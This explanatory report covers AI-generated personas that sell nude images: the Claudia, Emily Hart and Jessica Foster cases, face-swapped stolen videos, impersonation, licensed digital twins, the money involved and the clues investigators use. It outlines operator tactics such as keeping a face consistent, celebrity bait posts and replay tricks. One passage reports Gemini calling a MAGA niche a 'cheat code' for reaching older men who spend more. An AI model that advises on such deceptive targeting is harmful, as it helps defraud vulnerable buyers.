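# AI-generated personas that sell nude images: how they are detected and whom they harm

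## The Claudia case and the kinds of synthetic persona

A synthetic persona is an online identity whose pictures are wholly or partly AI-generated and are presented as showing the same person. Since 2023, people have used such personas to sell nude images, often to buyers who believe the woman is real. An early and well-documented case is "Claudia", supposedly 19 years old, whom two computer science students invented and whose pictures they posted on Reddit.

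The post that drew the most attention appeared on the Reddit forum r/faces with the caption "F/19 feeling pretty today." It showed a pale young woman with straight black bangs and blue-green eyes, in a grey tank top. According to PetaPixel's *Lonely Redditors Duped into Paying for Nude Pics of AI-Generated Woman*, she got hundreds of replies, most of them compliments. The students also posted lewd pictures of her on other forums, including r/normalnudes and r/amihot, and sold nudes by private message. They told Dickson (2023) anonymously, in *They’re Selling Nudes of Imaginary Women on Reddit*, that the scheme began more or less as a joke. They had seen a Reddit post by a man who made $500 by catfishing (posing online as someone else) with photographs of real women. They tried the same thing with an AI-generated woman and, by their own account, made about $100.

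Other Reddit users stopped the sales. One commenter on r/faces, promising to "kill your fantasy", wrote that Claudia was an AI creation and that anyone who had worked with AI image models could tell, but pointed to no particular flaw. *Reddit users unknowingly buy nude images of AI-generated woman*, in The Independent, reports that AI researchers noticed strange details in the backgrounds and blemishes on her skin that changed position from one picture to the next. Many users reported the r/faces post, and the moderators replied that the photo might or might not be AI-generated and that "it is not against our rules" either way. One moderator told Dickson that the principle was caveat emptor, let the buyer beware, and that whatever people did outside the forum because they thought the picture was real "is on them". The moderators of r/amihot instead began requiring members to provide a short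 video clip as proof of identity.

The students' defence was similar to the r/faces moderator's. They told Dickson, "We never really said those are pictures of a real person," and said that buyers never asked and "just assumed". They thought a buyer who was looking for porn and got porn had no reason to complain. They also compared themselves to VTubers, online entertainers who perform as invented characters.

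The last point has some merit, since people have always played characters online, but a VTuber's audience can normally see that the character is a drawing. A caption that gives a sex and an age, as people on Reddit do when they introduce themselves, amounts to a claim that the person is real. The students also described the account as "just a test to see if you can fool people with AI pictures", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the buyers fooled themselves.

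Claudia was probably not the only such persona at the time. That April, synthetic-media researchers told the Washington Post that they believed they had found AI-generated women on several platforms, in accounts that charged for more pictures. Fox News, summarising the Post's report, listed Twitter, Instagram and OnlyFans among the platforms involved. Its summary does not give the number of accounts or explain how the researchers recognised them, so it supports little more than the claim that the practice had spread beyond two students on Reddit.

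### Generators, operators and paid pages

The students made Claudia with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Developers train this kind of AI model on billions of existing images, and it produces new ones from a text description or from other pictures. The students asked for a selfie of a woman in her house, without makeup, with straight black shoulder-length hair, bangs and a simple background. Used in this simple way, the model generates each picture separately and keeps no record of where it put a mole in the last one, which would explain why Claudia's blemishes moved between pictures.

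The operator of a synthetic persona is the person or group that runs it and collects the money. The term is useful because ordinary phrases such as "Claudia posted" and "Claudia sells" credit the actions to somebody who does not exist. Claudia's operators were two students, but a buyer could not have known this or anything else about them.

Many later operators sell through a paid page, a subscription account for explicit material on a site such as OnlyFans or its competitor Fanvue. The students had none, which Dickson attributes to the subscription sites' identity checks on creators, which don't apply to private messages on Reddit. Ashley, a sex-worker organiser who works on technology platforms, told Dickson that OnlyFans would probably refuse personas like Claudia. The checks exist to make sure that no one is being exploited, and "no one can confirm consent" for an invented woman.

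Fanvue, by contrast, allows AI-generated personas. Indicator's *How AI generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* describes half a dozen synthetic influencers with roughly a million Instagram followers between them. All but one had a Fanvue profile.

### Whose face, whose body and whose consent

Dickson also interviewed Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who distinguished deepfake pornography, which uses a real person's face without consent, from images of invented women such as Claudia. Farid said that deepfake pornography "should be illegal" and that the question is "black and white and easy in some ways". About invented women, Farid said only that "it's more complicated".

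The distinction between real and fictional people is sound but incomplete, because some personas are both. An operator can put an invented face on a real woman's video, creating a persona with a fictional name and life story but an actual human body. Asking about the face and the body separately, and then who agreed to what, gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Face | Body | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
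| Wholly invented person | Generated | Generated | No identifiable person to ask |
| Invented face on a real body | Generated | A real woman's, from her own photos or videos | None from the woman whose body it is |
| Impersonation | A real person's | Generated, or another real person's | None from anyone shown |
| Licensed digital twin | AI copy of a performer's | AI copy of the same performer's | The performer's, by agreement |

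Claudia was a wholly invented person. A much more successful one is Jessica Foster, a supposed blonde soldier and Donald Trump supporter whose Instagram account gained more than a million followers in about four months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found no public record of her military service, and experts thought an image generator had probably produced her.

Most of the usual objections to fake nudes do not apply to a persona of this kind. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), a paper on American law, argues that where the image depicts no real person there is "no invasion of privacy, no violation of bodily autonomy", and so none of the harms that led courts to uphold laws against sharing people's intimate images. The main remaining objection is that buyers are deceived, because they think they are paying a woman, perhaps one who reads their messages, when they are paying somebody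 else.

One objection to setting consent aside is that the generator was trained on images of real people, most of whom probably never agreed to it. Farid told Dickson that a model can occasionally reproduce an image from its training data, so a person with a picture on Facebook might find their likeness in a stranger's pornography. Farid thought this was unlikely and infrequent, but important because it can happen at all.

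Miranda Wei, a researcher at Princeton University, raises a related worry in Global Voices' *AI porn isn't regulated* (2026), that outsiders cannot verify that the training data leave out the worst material on the internet, including nonconsensual content of children. Both worries are good reasons to object to how developers build image generators, but they apply just as much to a generated picture of a lawyer at a desk, and they give no reason why Claudia's operators in particular should have asked anyone.

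An account selling nudes of an invented woman can also use real people's faces to advertise them, even if the nudes themselves show nobody real. The synthetic influencer accounts that Indicator studied grew their audiences by posting fake pictures of their personas with celebrities. One account posted three images of its persona in a gym with the wrestler and actor John Cena and got over 3.2 million likes.

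### A real body under an invented face

An impostor took videos from a model named Suarez, who had nearly 500,000 followers on both Instagram and TikTok, and replaced the face. The impostor built a large following under the name Elizabeth Reid and earned money from fans' gifts and from pornography. In 2024 people kept sending Suarez the altered videos. Suarez told Fortune (2024) that they recognised the background, which in most of the original videos was Suarez's parents' home.

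The technique is a face swap, which replaces the face in an existing photo or video and keeps the body and the scene. 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real womens bodies* reports that a persona named "Sophie Skye" was made largely from videos stolen from BlackWidOF, an OnlyFans model with 1.6 million followers on TikTok. Harrison Dupré's *Stolen Faces* reports the same thing on Reddit, where a scammer put a new face on photos of Bunni, a 25-year-old British OnlyFans creator, and presented the result as "Sofía", a 19-year-old from Spain. Thieves had taken Bunni's pictures before, as often happens to people in that line of work, but they had usually left her face unchanged.

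Here the seller both deceives the buyer and uses a woman's pictures without her consent. The buyer sees a real woman's body but believes it belongs to "Sofía", who does not exist. The real woman published or sold the pictures as herself, for her own income, and never agreed to their use for another persona.

The law paper's argument about invented people does not cover her either, because it depends on there being no real person in the picture. She is real, though hard to identify. The swap removes her face, so she may find out only if somebody recognizes another detail, such as the wallpaper. A buyer has no easy way to tell "Sophie Skye" from a persona like Claudia, because the pictures present both as unknown young women.

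### Impersonation

In the first week of January 2026, a stranger told Kylie Brewer on TikTok that there was an OnlyFans page in her name, and another asked whether she had two accounts or "is someone pretending to be you". 404 Media's *'The Most Dejected I’ve Ever Felt'* reports that harassers had used Grok, the chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make nude pictures of Brewer, which were then posted on the page. This is the case Farid called easy, nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means nude or sexual images of a real person, genuine or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent.

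Here both the consent question and the deception concern a particular, recognisable person. People who came across the page could conclude that Brewer had posed for the pictures and was selling them. That matters for the legal argument about such images. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* argues that laws against them face serious obstacles in the United States even when the image shows a real person, partly because AI-generated images "do not purport to assert" that the person actually did what they show.

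That may be true of an image whose maker labels it as fake, but it poorly describes a paid page that carries a real woman's name and profile. The page presents the pictures as hers, and at least one person who saw it could not tell whether they were. Although Brewer's friend thought the images looked unreal, the page still made a false claim about who was in them.

Impersonation can also wrong two people at once. Grok could generate a body for Brewer, but the older way to make a deepfake is to paste the target's face onto a performer's body in existing pornography. Public discussion has mostly been about the person whose face is used. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) is about the performers, who did not consent to the new use of their bodies.

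### Licensed digital twins

A digital twin is an AI copy of a real performer, who licenses it and profits from it. The British OnlyFans creator Lily Phillips launched one in October 2026 with OhChat, which specialises in them. For $9.99, fans get pictures, videos, texts, voice messages and live camera calls from a program that imitates Phillips's looks and voice, according to TMZ's *Porn Star Lily Phillips Plans to 'Sleep' with 10K Men* (2026). Phillips reasoned that one person has only so many hours in a day. Two weeks later, the former adult performer Lana Rhoades announced a twin through another company, Candy AI, to offer explicit content without physically performing it, according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-Adult Star Lana Rhoades Launches $13.99 AI Twin To Continue Career* (2026).

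*'She never sleeps'*, a 2025 CNN report by Kemp, explains how OhChat obtains consent. The performer submits 30 images and talks to a bot for half an hour. An agreement then sets out what the twin may do, including which of four levels of explicitness it may reach. The former glamour model Katie Price chose the second level, which allows topless pictures and sexual chat but no full nudity. Performers keep 80% of the revenue and can delete the twin at any time. These terms are as described by Nic Young, the company's chief executive. If they hold in practice, performers have a say in the pictures, a share of the money and a way to stop, none of which Brewer and Bunni ever had.

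The agreement between Phillips and the company separates a twin of her from an impersonation, since the pictures could look much the same. It establishes her consent but doesn't determine what the buyer believes. Phillips said that a twin is fine "as long as people understand what they're interacting with", and Young told Kemp that OhChat is clear about this from the start. Young also said that it is not in users' interest "to be reminded overtly that this is all AI".

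## How the personas are made and sold

The maker of a digital twin can start from pictures of a real performer, but the operator of an invented persona has to get an image generator to produce the same imaginary woman hundreds of times, in different rooms and clothes. This was hard in 2023, which is why Claudia's blemishes moved from one picture to the next. It has since become much easier, and whether a persona earns money or goes unnoticed now seems to depend mostly on marketing.

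### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion, the generator behind Claudia, is a diffusion model, and many later generators work on the same principle. To train one, developers take a photograph with a caption and mix random noise into it, like static on an old television:

noisy picture = √a × photograph + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1. When it is near 1, the photograph is only slightly speckled, and when it is near 0, the picture is almost all noise. The model receives the noisy picture, the caption and a, and estimates the noise. The developers then adjust the model to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and the noise they added. After enough pictures, the model gets good at telling the noise from the photograph, which it can do only by learning how faces, rooms and skin usually look.

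To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, with no photograph underneath. The model estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, typically a few dozen times, until a picture is left. The early rounds set the broad layout, such as the position of the head, and the later ones add details such as eyelashes and wallpaper. The description guides every round. The model usually makes one estimate with the description and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the picture matches the description more closely.

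Nothing in this procedure refers to a particular woman. A vast number of faces fit a request for straight black hair, bangs and no makeup, and the starting static largely determines which one appears. New static produces a different face, which at best resembles the previous one. Reusing the same static does only a little to preserve the face, because changing "bedroom" to "beach" in the description alters every round that follows.

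### Keeping the same face

One way to keep a character's face the same across pictures is to train a finished model a little further on a small set of pictures of her, until it connects her face with a made-up name. This changes only a small part of the model, which people can store as a separate file and share or sell. Many newer generators can do without this step because they accept a reference picture along with the text description and reproduce the face in the new picture. Google's Nano Banana Pro works this way.

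Video generators process a run of frames together to keep the face consistent from one frame to the next, and they can start from a finished still image. The face tends to become less consistent in longer clips and when the woman turns her head.

The quality of the generated images is still uneven. KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, a podcast episode about a synthetic Trump supporter, includes an interview with the medical student who made her with Nano Banana Pro and goes by Sam. He found that the generator made mistakes with her hair and never got her eyes quite right, so he gave her a red "Make America Great Again" cap and sunglasses in many pictures, even indoors and at night. He mostly avoided video, which looked less convincing.

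Another persona, a supposed Australian mine worker called Bindi Raye, had a face that looked different from post to post, according to LADbible's *Truth behind viral influencer dubbed 'every guy's dream girl'* (2026). She still had more than 80,000 followers, apparently because inconsistency matters little to people who scroll past one picture at a time.

Both remedies work just as well on photographs of a real woman, so it can be unclear whether a persona is wholly invented. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) reports that Sam fed a picture of the actress Sydney Sweeney into a custom AI tool when he was designing Emily. Nobody seems to have asked Sweeney. The borrowing was apparently not obvious, since the journalist EJ Dickson, who studied the account, thought Emily looked a little like Jennifer Lawrence.

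People who can't make such tools themselves can pay someone who can. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines "bounties" on Civitai, a site where people share AI models and pictures. A bounty is a public offer of payment for a piece of AI-generated content or for a tool. The study covers every public request from the scheme's first 14 months. Requests for tools that steer models toward content they were not trained to produce dominated the market. Requests for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material grew steadily until they made up more than half of all bounties, and some users asked for explicit deepfakes, which Civitai's rules forbid. Because the study counts only requests, it doesn't show how many of these customers went on to run a persona.

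### What a face swap keeps and replaces

A face swap begins with real footage. The software finds the face in each frame and works out its position, angle, expression and lighting. It then generates a face that has the persona's features but matches the original in those respects, and blends it into the frame. The rest of the footage stays the same, including the body, hands, any tattoos, clothes, movement and room. The sound also stays the same unless the operator replaces it.

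Putting an invented face on videos of a real woman solves two of the hardest problems for an operator. The body looks the same in every clip because it belongs to one woman, and it moves naturally because she was filmed. The software can apply the same face each time. If an operator takes videos from several women, the persona's face stays the same but her body changes.

The method also needs a steady supply of other people's videos. Social media has plenty of them, and copying them is free, so for a few years stealing them was probably the cheapest way to get convincing video of a woman who doesn't exist. Video generators may be removing that advantage, although Sam's experience in early 2026 suggests they had not yet done so for an amateur.

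### From a free post to a paid page

Instagram's nudity rules prevent operators from selling explicit pictures there. Paid pages allow such pictures, but it is hard for strangers to discover new creators on them. Operators therefore usually post free pictures on Instagram, TikTok or Facebook and link to the paid page in their profile. *Fanvue*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra, describes these links as the way fans find creators on Fanvue. It also lists the dependence on Instagram and TikTok as a risk to the business, because TikTok already bans links to OnlyFans.

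The free pictures compete with many other pictures of attractive women, so operators look for a theme that sets theirs apart. Bindi Raye, for example, was supposedly a 20-year-old "fly-in, fly-out" worker, someone who flies to a remote site for a set number of days and then flies home. Her pictures showed her in a partly unbuttoned high-visibility jacket, and her persona included opinions about the food at work and a favourite sports team. LADbible, drawing on an investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that the jacket sometimes carried the logo of a real mining company. The company said that it had never hired her or anyone who looked like her.

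The persona of Jessica Foster, a supposed soldier, was built around the army and Donald Trump. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the political theme of such accounts helps their pictures reach people's news feeds. She also said that AI has helped the accounts multiply because they are easy to create, can be customised endlessly and offer a clear way to make money.

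A theme, such as a job at a mine, gives the operator something to post about every day and a group of people to target. It probably also makes the persona more believable, because a woman who mentions her shifts and colleagues and complains about the canteen appears to have a life outside the pictures. Few followers will check whether the mining company employs her.

Some operators instead attract an audience by showing their personas with celebrities. Indicator's study of half a dozen synthetic influencers includes @ayannasoblack, an account that showed a young woman with very dark skin. The operator credited her looks to "South Sudan Genetics". On December 7 the operator posted a picture of her in bed with a man who looked exactly like the porn actor Johnny Sins. The next day's picture showed her with the actor Dwayne Johnson in a Planet Fitness gym and got over 525,000 likes. The pictures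 with John Cena followed on December 12 and got 3.2 million likes.

The six accounts together had only about a million followers, so at least two thirds of the people who liked the Cena pictures followed none of them. The bait is meant to get a persona in front of strangers. The other accounts used famous people including Cristiano Ronaldo, Elon Musk, Danny DeVito and Jeffrey Epstein.

@ayannasoblack gained hundreds of thousands of followers in this way, and many of them praised her looks in the comments. Likes don't measure sales, though, and a man who likes a picture of John Cena in a gym may have no interest in the woman next to him. Most of the accounts didn't disclose on Instagram that the woman was synthetic. Their operators also appeared to have arranged their Fanvue profiles to partly hide it there, according to Indicator. A customer who followed the link could therefore get as far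 as paying without having seen a clear statement that she was AI-generated.

### What the customer buys, and who answers

A customer usually starts with a monthly subscription to the paid page, which buys access to some of the pictures and the right to send messages. The operator can charge extra for more explicit material, take tips and sell pictures made to a customer's request. Fanvue keeps 20% of these payments, the same share as OnlyFans, according to Sacra. Custom pictures suit synthetic personas particularly well because the operator can generate them without the photo shoot a real performer would need.

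Messages are different, because hundreds of customers may each expect a reply. Fanvue offers software for this. According to Sacra, it generates messages that imitate a creator's writing style and voice notes that imitate the creator's voice. If the woman is invented, the operator chooses her writing style and voice. Because the conversations are largely automated, one operator can run several personas at once. Fanvue also lets agencies connect their own systems to its chats, so the replies on some pages may come from an agency. A subscriber has no reliable way to tell whether the replies come from the operator, an employee or a program.

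Sam let software write some replies and wrote others himself. He told KQED that he received 100 to 300 Instagram messages a day and ignored most of them because they earned him nothing. Fanvue subscribers had to pay to unlock messages, so he made sure they got replies, which Fanvue's software wrote based on earlier chats. He still read what people wrote and had to look at what they sent, including videos of themselves masturbating. He says that when subscribers sent extra tips, he wrote back himself and told them that Emily was artificial.

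### Emily Hart

Dickson, who had interviewed Claudia's makers in 2023, told Sam's story in WIRED in April 2026. The article is the fullest account so far of how one operator worked. Sam was 22, in his last year of medical school in northern India, and hoped to emigrate to the United States. Ars Technica's *Indian med student rakes in thousands with AI-generated MAGA hottie* (2026) reports that he spent most of the money his parents gave him on licensing exams. He told KQED that the part-time jobs open to students paid about a dollar an hour, or roughly $100 a month for four hours a day. He had already tried online fitness coaching, selling study notes and making AI videos for YouTube.

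Sam got the idea from another persona, "a blonde military girl" he saw on Instagram whose pictures with Donald Trump got enormous numbers of likes. He recognised her as AI-generated and decided to make a persona of his own. He didn't name her, but the description fits Jessica Foster.

His first persona, an Indian woman, failed. He thought this was because the generator's Indian women looked fake and Indian men were much less willing to pay. He had never seen anyone tip in India. So he switched to an American persona for an American audience. Gemini, Google's chatbot, supplied the name Emily Hart and the outline of her life as a blonde nurse from Buffalo living in New York.

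#### Gemini's part in it

Sam gave WIRED a transcript in which Gemini wrote that a generic "hot girl" would be "competing with a million other models". It called a "MAGA/conservative niche" a "cheat code", saying that conservatives, especially older American men, often have more money to spend and are more loyal. A Google spokesperson countered, in comments to The Independent (*Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer*, 2026), that Sam had asked Gemini how to reach people with particular political beliefs and that it had answered the question.

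The two accounts differ less than they seem to. According to The Independent, Sam gave Gemini some options and it picked the conservative one, so he already had the idea. He had also seen a pro-Trump persona succeed, and he told KQED that Emily's first four or five messages all came from Trump supporters who seemed to be in their sixties and seventies. He might well have ended up with the same audience without Gemini.

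But Google's description omits that the quoted lines advise on which audience to pick rather than how to reach one. They recommend one group as a better source of money than others. Dickson made clear on the podcast that Gemini did not describe these men as easy to fool. Sam held that opinion, as did Dickson to some extent.

#### Getting attention

Sam started posting in January 2026. The pictures showed Emily ice fishing in a bikini, drinking beer and firing a rifle, with captions opposing immigration and abortion, views he didn't hold. He called the method "rage bait", and ThePrint reports that he welcomed angry comments from liberals because they also made the posts more visible. He told WIRED he spent 30 to 50 minutes a day on this, while KQED reports 30 minutes to an hour.

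One of his tricks was to make clips of four to six seconds that showed Emily in ordinary clothes, with a picture of her in a swimsuit slipped in for a fraction of a second. Viewers replayed the clip, sometimes five or six times, to see the picture properly. He believed that Instagram counted replays as a sign of quality and showed the clip to more people. He said his normal posts got 200 or 300 views, while these got between 10,000 and 50,000.

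Sam also tried a liberal persona, a young woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring who posed with coffee in Brooklyn. It failed, and commenters called it AI slop. Sam concluded that Trump supporters are "super dumb people", but he had tried only one persona of each kind. Dickson noticed that the liberal persona was much less developed than Emily, and Sam was already busy with Emily. The two audiences also saw different pictures and captions, on accounts of different ages. The failure suggests that copying the formula with a different hair colour isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about which voters are more gullible.

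#### Followers, views and money

Nearly all the numbers come from Sam, so they need some care. He told KQED that it took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers, and that within another week he had 14,000 or 15,000 followers and 20 million views. ThePrint, following WIRED, gives a consistent figure of more than 10,000 followers within a month. However, the Daily Dot quotes him saying that "every Reel" was getting three million or five million views. That can't be true of the period when he made the posts that got 200 views and the tricks that got 50,000. Perhaps he was remembering a few very good days at the end.

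A sceptic on X noted that the account had only 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. Instagram had removed the original account two months earlier, so the sceptic was probably looking at a leftover page.

Sam generated the nudes with Grok, because Gemini doesn't allow explicit pictures, and sold them by subscription on Fanvue. Instagram's nudity rules had never applied to them because he didn't sell them there. Customers tipped him $10 or $20 at a time, and once $50. He also sold T-shirts, one of which read "PTSD: Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats".

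KQED says he made a few thousand dollars within days of opening the Fanvue page, and ThePrint says he made a few thousand dollars a month. Neither mentions a bank statement or a payout record, and the monthly figure covers very few months. Instagram banned the account in February for "fraudulent" activity, at most eight weeks after he opened it and perhaps only a few weeks after it became popular. The Facebook page was still up when WIRED published its story in April, but had apparently gone by the time The Independent wrote about it shortly afterwards.

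A few thousand dollars would be an unusually good result for a beginner. IBTimes UK's *Erika Eleniak's OnlyFans Success Is Rare* (2026) uses the platform's accounts to put the average creator's earnings at about $1,250 a year. Sam's claim could still be true, since that average includes many people who earn almost nothing, and he had 15,000 followers and would have needed only a hundred customers spending $30 each. But a journalist sought out his case because the account had done well, so it doesn't represent the personas that nobody followed, including Sam's own two failures.

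### A thousand accounts, and the people who sell the method

The widest look at the trade is 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*, produced with support from WIRED and published in November 2024. Reporters reviewed more than 1,000 AI-generated Instagram accounts, guides to the business, and channels on the chat service Discord where operators traded tips. "AI pimping" is slang used by the operators, or at least in the guides. Hundreds of the accounts posted videos taken from real models and adult performers, with the women's faces replaced by AI-generated ones, and linked to paid pages, dating sites or AI apps. The reporters found that anyone could do this with off-the-shelf tools, some of which were available in Apple's and Google's app stores.

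Around 900 of the accounts came from a list by Alexios Mantzarlis, a trust and safety researcher at Cornell Tech who had come across one while using Instagram. Mantzarlis thought another 900 would have been easy to find, and stopped only because Instagram restricted the account he was using to collect them. Jason Koebler of 404 Media thought there were too many to track, according to Marketplace's *“AI pimping” accounts are exploding on social media* (2024).

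A list compiled this way gives a minimum number of synthetic personas that used real women's bodies, but it can't be used to estimate the share that did. Instagram tends to show people more of what they have already looked at, so a search that starts from one stolen video will probably turn up others like it. The review shows that the practice was common and organised by late 2024, though the share may have changed since then as generators improved.

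*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of accounts that publish AI-generated posts in bulk on TikTok and Instagram, found some that specialised in sexual material and others that used their posts to promote guides to making money from AI content. The guides suggest a second way to make money, from people who want to run personas themselves. Sam first heard about earning money from AI clips through advertisements on Instagram.

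A lawsuit in Arizona describes a much larger business of this kind. In January 2026, three women sued several men and companies, chiefly alleging that they made pornography out of the women's Instagram photos. According to the Phoenix television station ABC15, the complaint also alleges that the defendants sold their method, teaching thousands of subscribers to copy it through "Blueprints" and a service called AI ModelForge. Subscribers paid $24.95 a month for the course, according to AI Law Wiki. The Independent's *Arizona women sue AI startup coach* adds that the men allegedly sold access to erotic chatbots based on the women.

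These are the plaintiffs' allegations. The defendants had not responded when the news site Axios published *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (March 2026), and its reporters couldn't reach them for comment.

If the price and the number of subscribers are roughly right, teaching people to create and sell personas may pay better than doing it. A thousand subscribers at $24.95 a month bring in almost $25,000 a month, and the teacher has no persona to maintain or messages to answer. This is also a reason to distrust the incomes that such courses advertise, since the sellers need students to believe the method works and have little reason to mention personas that earned nothing.

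### How much money there is

The best available figures for 2026 are for Fanvue, which matters more here than its larger rival, OnlyFans, because OnlyFans bans wholly synthetic personas. Fanvue said in a July press release that its revenue was running at $200 million a year, double the rate five months earlier. According to its website, its monthly revenue was $300,000 in late 2023.

Most of that money is unrelated to AI-generated personas. Fanvue's creators include the rapper Cardi B and a number of athletes, and many real people there use AI only to write captions or answer fans. The company says that 93% of its creators use at least one of its AI tools, but this figure doesn't show how many of them are synthetic personas.

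Sacra estimates that AI-generated creators account for about 15% of Fanvue's revenue, which is $30 million a year out of $200 million. It is unclear whether "revenue" means everything that fans pay or only the 20% that Fanvue keeps. In the first case, fans were spending about $30 million a year on AI-generated creators, and the operators kept $24 million after Fanvue's cut. In the second, fans were spending about $150 million, and the operators kept $120 million.

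Either total would need further correction, because some AI-generated creators on Fanvue sell no nudes and some may be licensed twins of real performers. The trade also exists outside Fanvue, on other paid pages and in private messages like those Claudia's makers used. A reasonable guess is that customers spend tens of millions of dollars a year on synthetic personas that sell explicit pictures, possibly more than a hundred million, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

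The number of operators is even harder to estimate. *MOMENT AI Influencer goes on bizarre awards acceptance speech rant* (2026), a Fanvue press release about an awards show for AI personalities, reports more than 2,000 entrants from around the world. Sacra gives a figure of only "a few hundred" AI creators, in a passage that may be older than the rest of its profile. Entrants competing for the show's $90,000 prize fund need not sell nudes, or anything at all, and many operators who do sell nudes would prefer to avoid a jury's scrutiny.

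Sacra says the top AI creators make more than $20,000 a month but doesn't name any of them. The figure may come from Fanvue, which sees the payments but also wants to recruit more operators. The reported earnings of Claudia ($100) and Emily Hart (thousands of dollars) come only from their makers. The $100 is easier to believe because there is little reason to invent such a small sum.

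## How investigators show that a person does not exist

Claudia's makers and Sam told reporters what they had done, but most operators never do. Whoever ran the Jessica Foster account did not answer the Washington Post's questions. Without an admission, investigators have to work from the pictures, the life story and the accounts' activity. They also have to distinguish whether an image is synthetic from whether the person in it exists.

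A real person can post a synthetic image, so proving that an image is fake is not enough to show that the person who posted it does not exist. In 2026 the influencer Lauren Blake Boultier shared an Instagram photo that seemed to show her at a tennis event. Another creator, Tatiana Elizabeth, said it was a picture of her own body with Boultier's face on it, and Boultier apologised, according to The Express Tribune's *White influencer faces backlash after using AI to post her face* (2026).

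Real footage can also be used to create a person who does not exist. Many of the "Sophie Skye" videos were recordings of BlackWidOF with a different face.

To show that a persona does not exist, investigators must establish that no living woman, under any name, has the persona's face. Many real adult performers use an invented name, age and home town, so evidence of a false name or job supports that claim only indirectly.

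### The evidence against Jessica Foster

*Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*, a March 2026 Washington Post investigation that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, sets out the evidence that Foster, the supposed soldier, does not exist. The clues vary a lot in strength, and some of the most quoted are among the weakest.

An Army spokeswoman told the Post that officials could find no records of Jessica Foster. This is good evidence that no soldier of that name had the career shown in the pictures, but the Army would also have no records of a civilian model who posed in costume under a stage name. Better image generators won't weaken this check, because it doesn't depend on how the pictures look. An operator can avoid it by giving the persona a job that nobody keeps records of.

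Investigators can do a similar check without a name by looking at whether the persona's claimed role is possible. Hundreds of AI-generated videos in early 2026 showed female Iranian soldiers and pilots cheering on their country's military, but Iran bars women from combat roles.

Foster also had no visible history before late 2025. The Post dates her first video to Thanksgiving of that year, while *Post-truth and beyond* (Diaz, 2026) says that her profile went live on December 14. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a video-advocacy group that researches deepfakes, pointed to "no history around her" and to the absence of a known photographer or other provenance for the images. A missing history would mean little for an ordinary young woman with a new account, since performers often start afresh under a new name, but it means more for somebody who supposedly travels with the president.

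Better image generators will make a lack of old photos a slightly weaker clue, because an operator could make years of birthday and graduation pictures in an afternoon. Other people's posts about the persona, such as a classmate's photo of the same graduation, are much harder to fake.

The insignia on her uniforms variously suggested that she was a staff sergeant, a graduate of the Army's Ranger School or a one-star general. A staff sergeant can be a Ranger School graduate, but cannot also be a general. In a picture of her holding Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's captured former president, the name tape on her uniform showed her first name instead of her surname, an error Diaz calls the "smoking gun". Diaz reports that military veterans and commenters on the conservative forum Free Republic spotted such errors.

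The wrong rank and name on a uniform seem too weak to show that a person does not exist, since a real woman could wear a costume she bought online. The errors show that the woman pictured wasn't a soldier in a proper uniform, but the Army's answer shows this more directly.

The operator can easily fix errors in a persona's surname or uniform by asking the generator for a particular name or giving it a photograph of a correct uniform. In *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel ‘Digital Stolen Valor’ Rise* (2026), the administrators of Military Phony, a group that tracks false claims of military service, note that AI-generated images can obscure or distort the rank insignia that experienced observers rely on. Distorted insignia may reveal that an image is fake, but investigators can't check insignia against the persona's claims if they are too blurred to read.

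Another picture showed Foster giving a speech to the "Border of Peace Conference", apparently a mangled version of Trump's Board of Peace. This is better evidence than the name tape, because a real speaker could wear a costume but couldn't change the conference's name. It shows that somebody fabricated the scene, though a real woman could have done so using her own image. Image generators now spell much better than they did, so investigators can't rely on such mistakes for long.

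The strongest evidence against Foster's biography comes from her supposed meetings with public figures, because other people photograph such occasions. In about four months and some 50 posts, the account showed her meeting Melania Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi, and walking across a tarmac with Donald Trump on the first day of the strikes on Iran. Diaz first came across her in Spanish sports coverage, because the account had posted pictures of her at a White House reception for Messi's team, Inter Miami. If she had stood there beside Trump and Messi, she should appear in press photographs of the reception, and somebody in the room should remember her.

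Investigators can check a persona's pictures from public events against news agency archives. This test should keep working as image generators improve, because they cannot add the persona to those archives. But it works only if the operator places the persona at an event that investigators can check, rather than at home with a cup of coffee. Like the other clues, a faked picture also doesn't prove that the person does not exist, since a real woman can paste herself into a picture with the president.

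#### What OnlyFans knew

Foster's Instagram profile at first linked to an OnlyFans page. An OnlyFans spokesperson told the Post that the company had removed the page for breaking its rules, which require every creator to be a verified human adult. NDTV's summary says the page was removed because the creator "had not been verified", which would suggest that OnlyFans had checked whether a real woman was behind the page and found none.

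But an OnlyFans spokesperson had earlier told Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) that the account belonged to a creator whose identity the company had checked, according to *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving*. Silverman subscribed to the free page and found photographs that appeared to show a real woman with her face hidden.

The two answers may be compatible. According to Diaz, OnlyFans allows AI-generated material only if it resembles the verified person and carries an #AI tag. A real woman could have passed the identity check and then broken that rule by selling pictures with a face that wasn't hers. In that case, the page's removal shows only that it broke the rules. Foster the soldier would still be invented, but some of the pictures her customers saw would have shown a real woman's body, perhaps that of the person taking the money.

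After the Post asked for comment, Foster's account posted a new picture of her aboard a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. The operator did not produce a real Foster, which would have settled whether she exists.

### Looking for flaws

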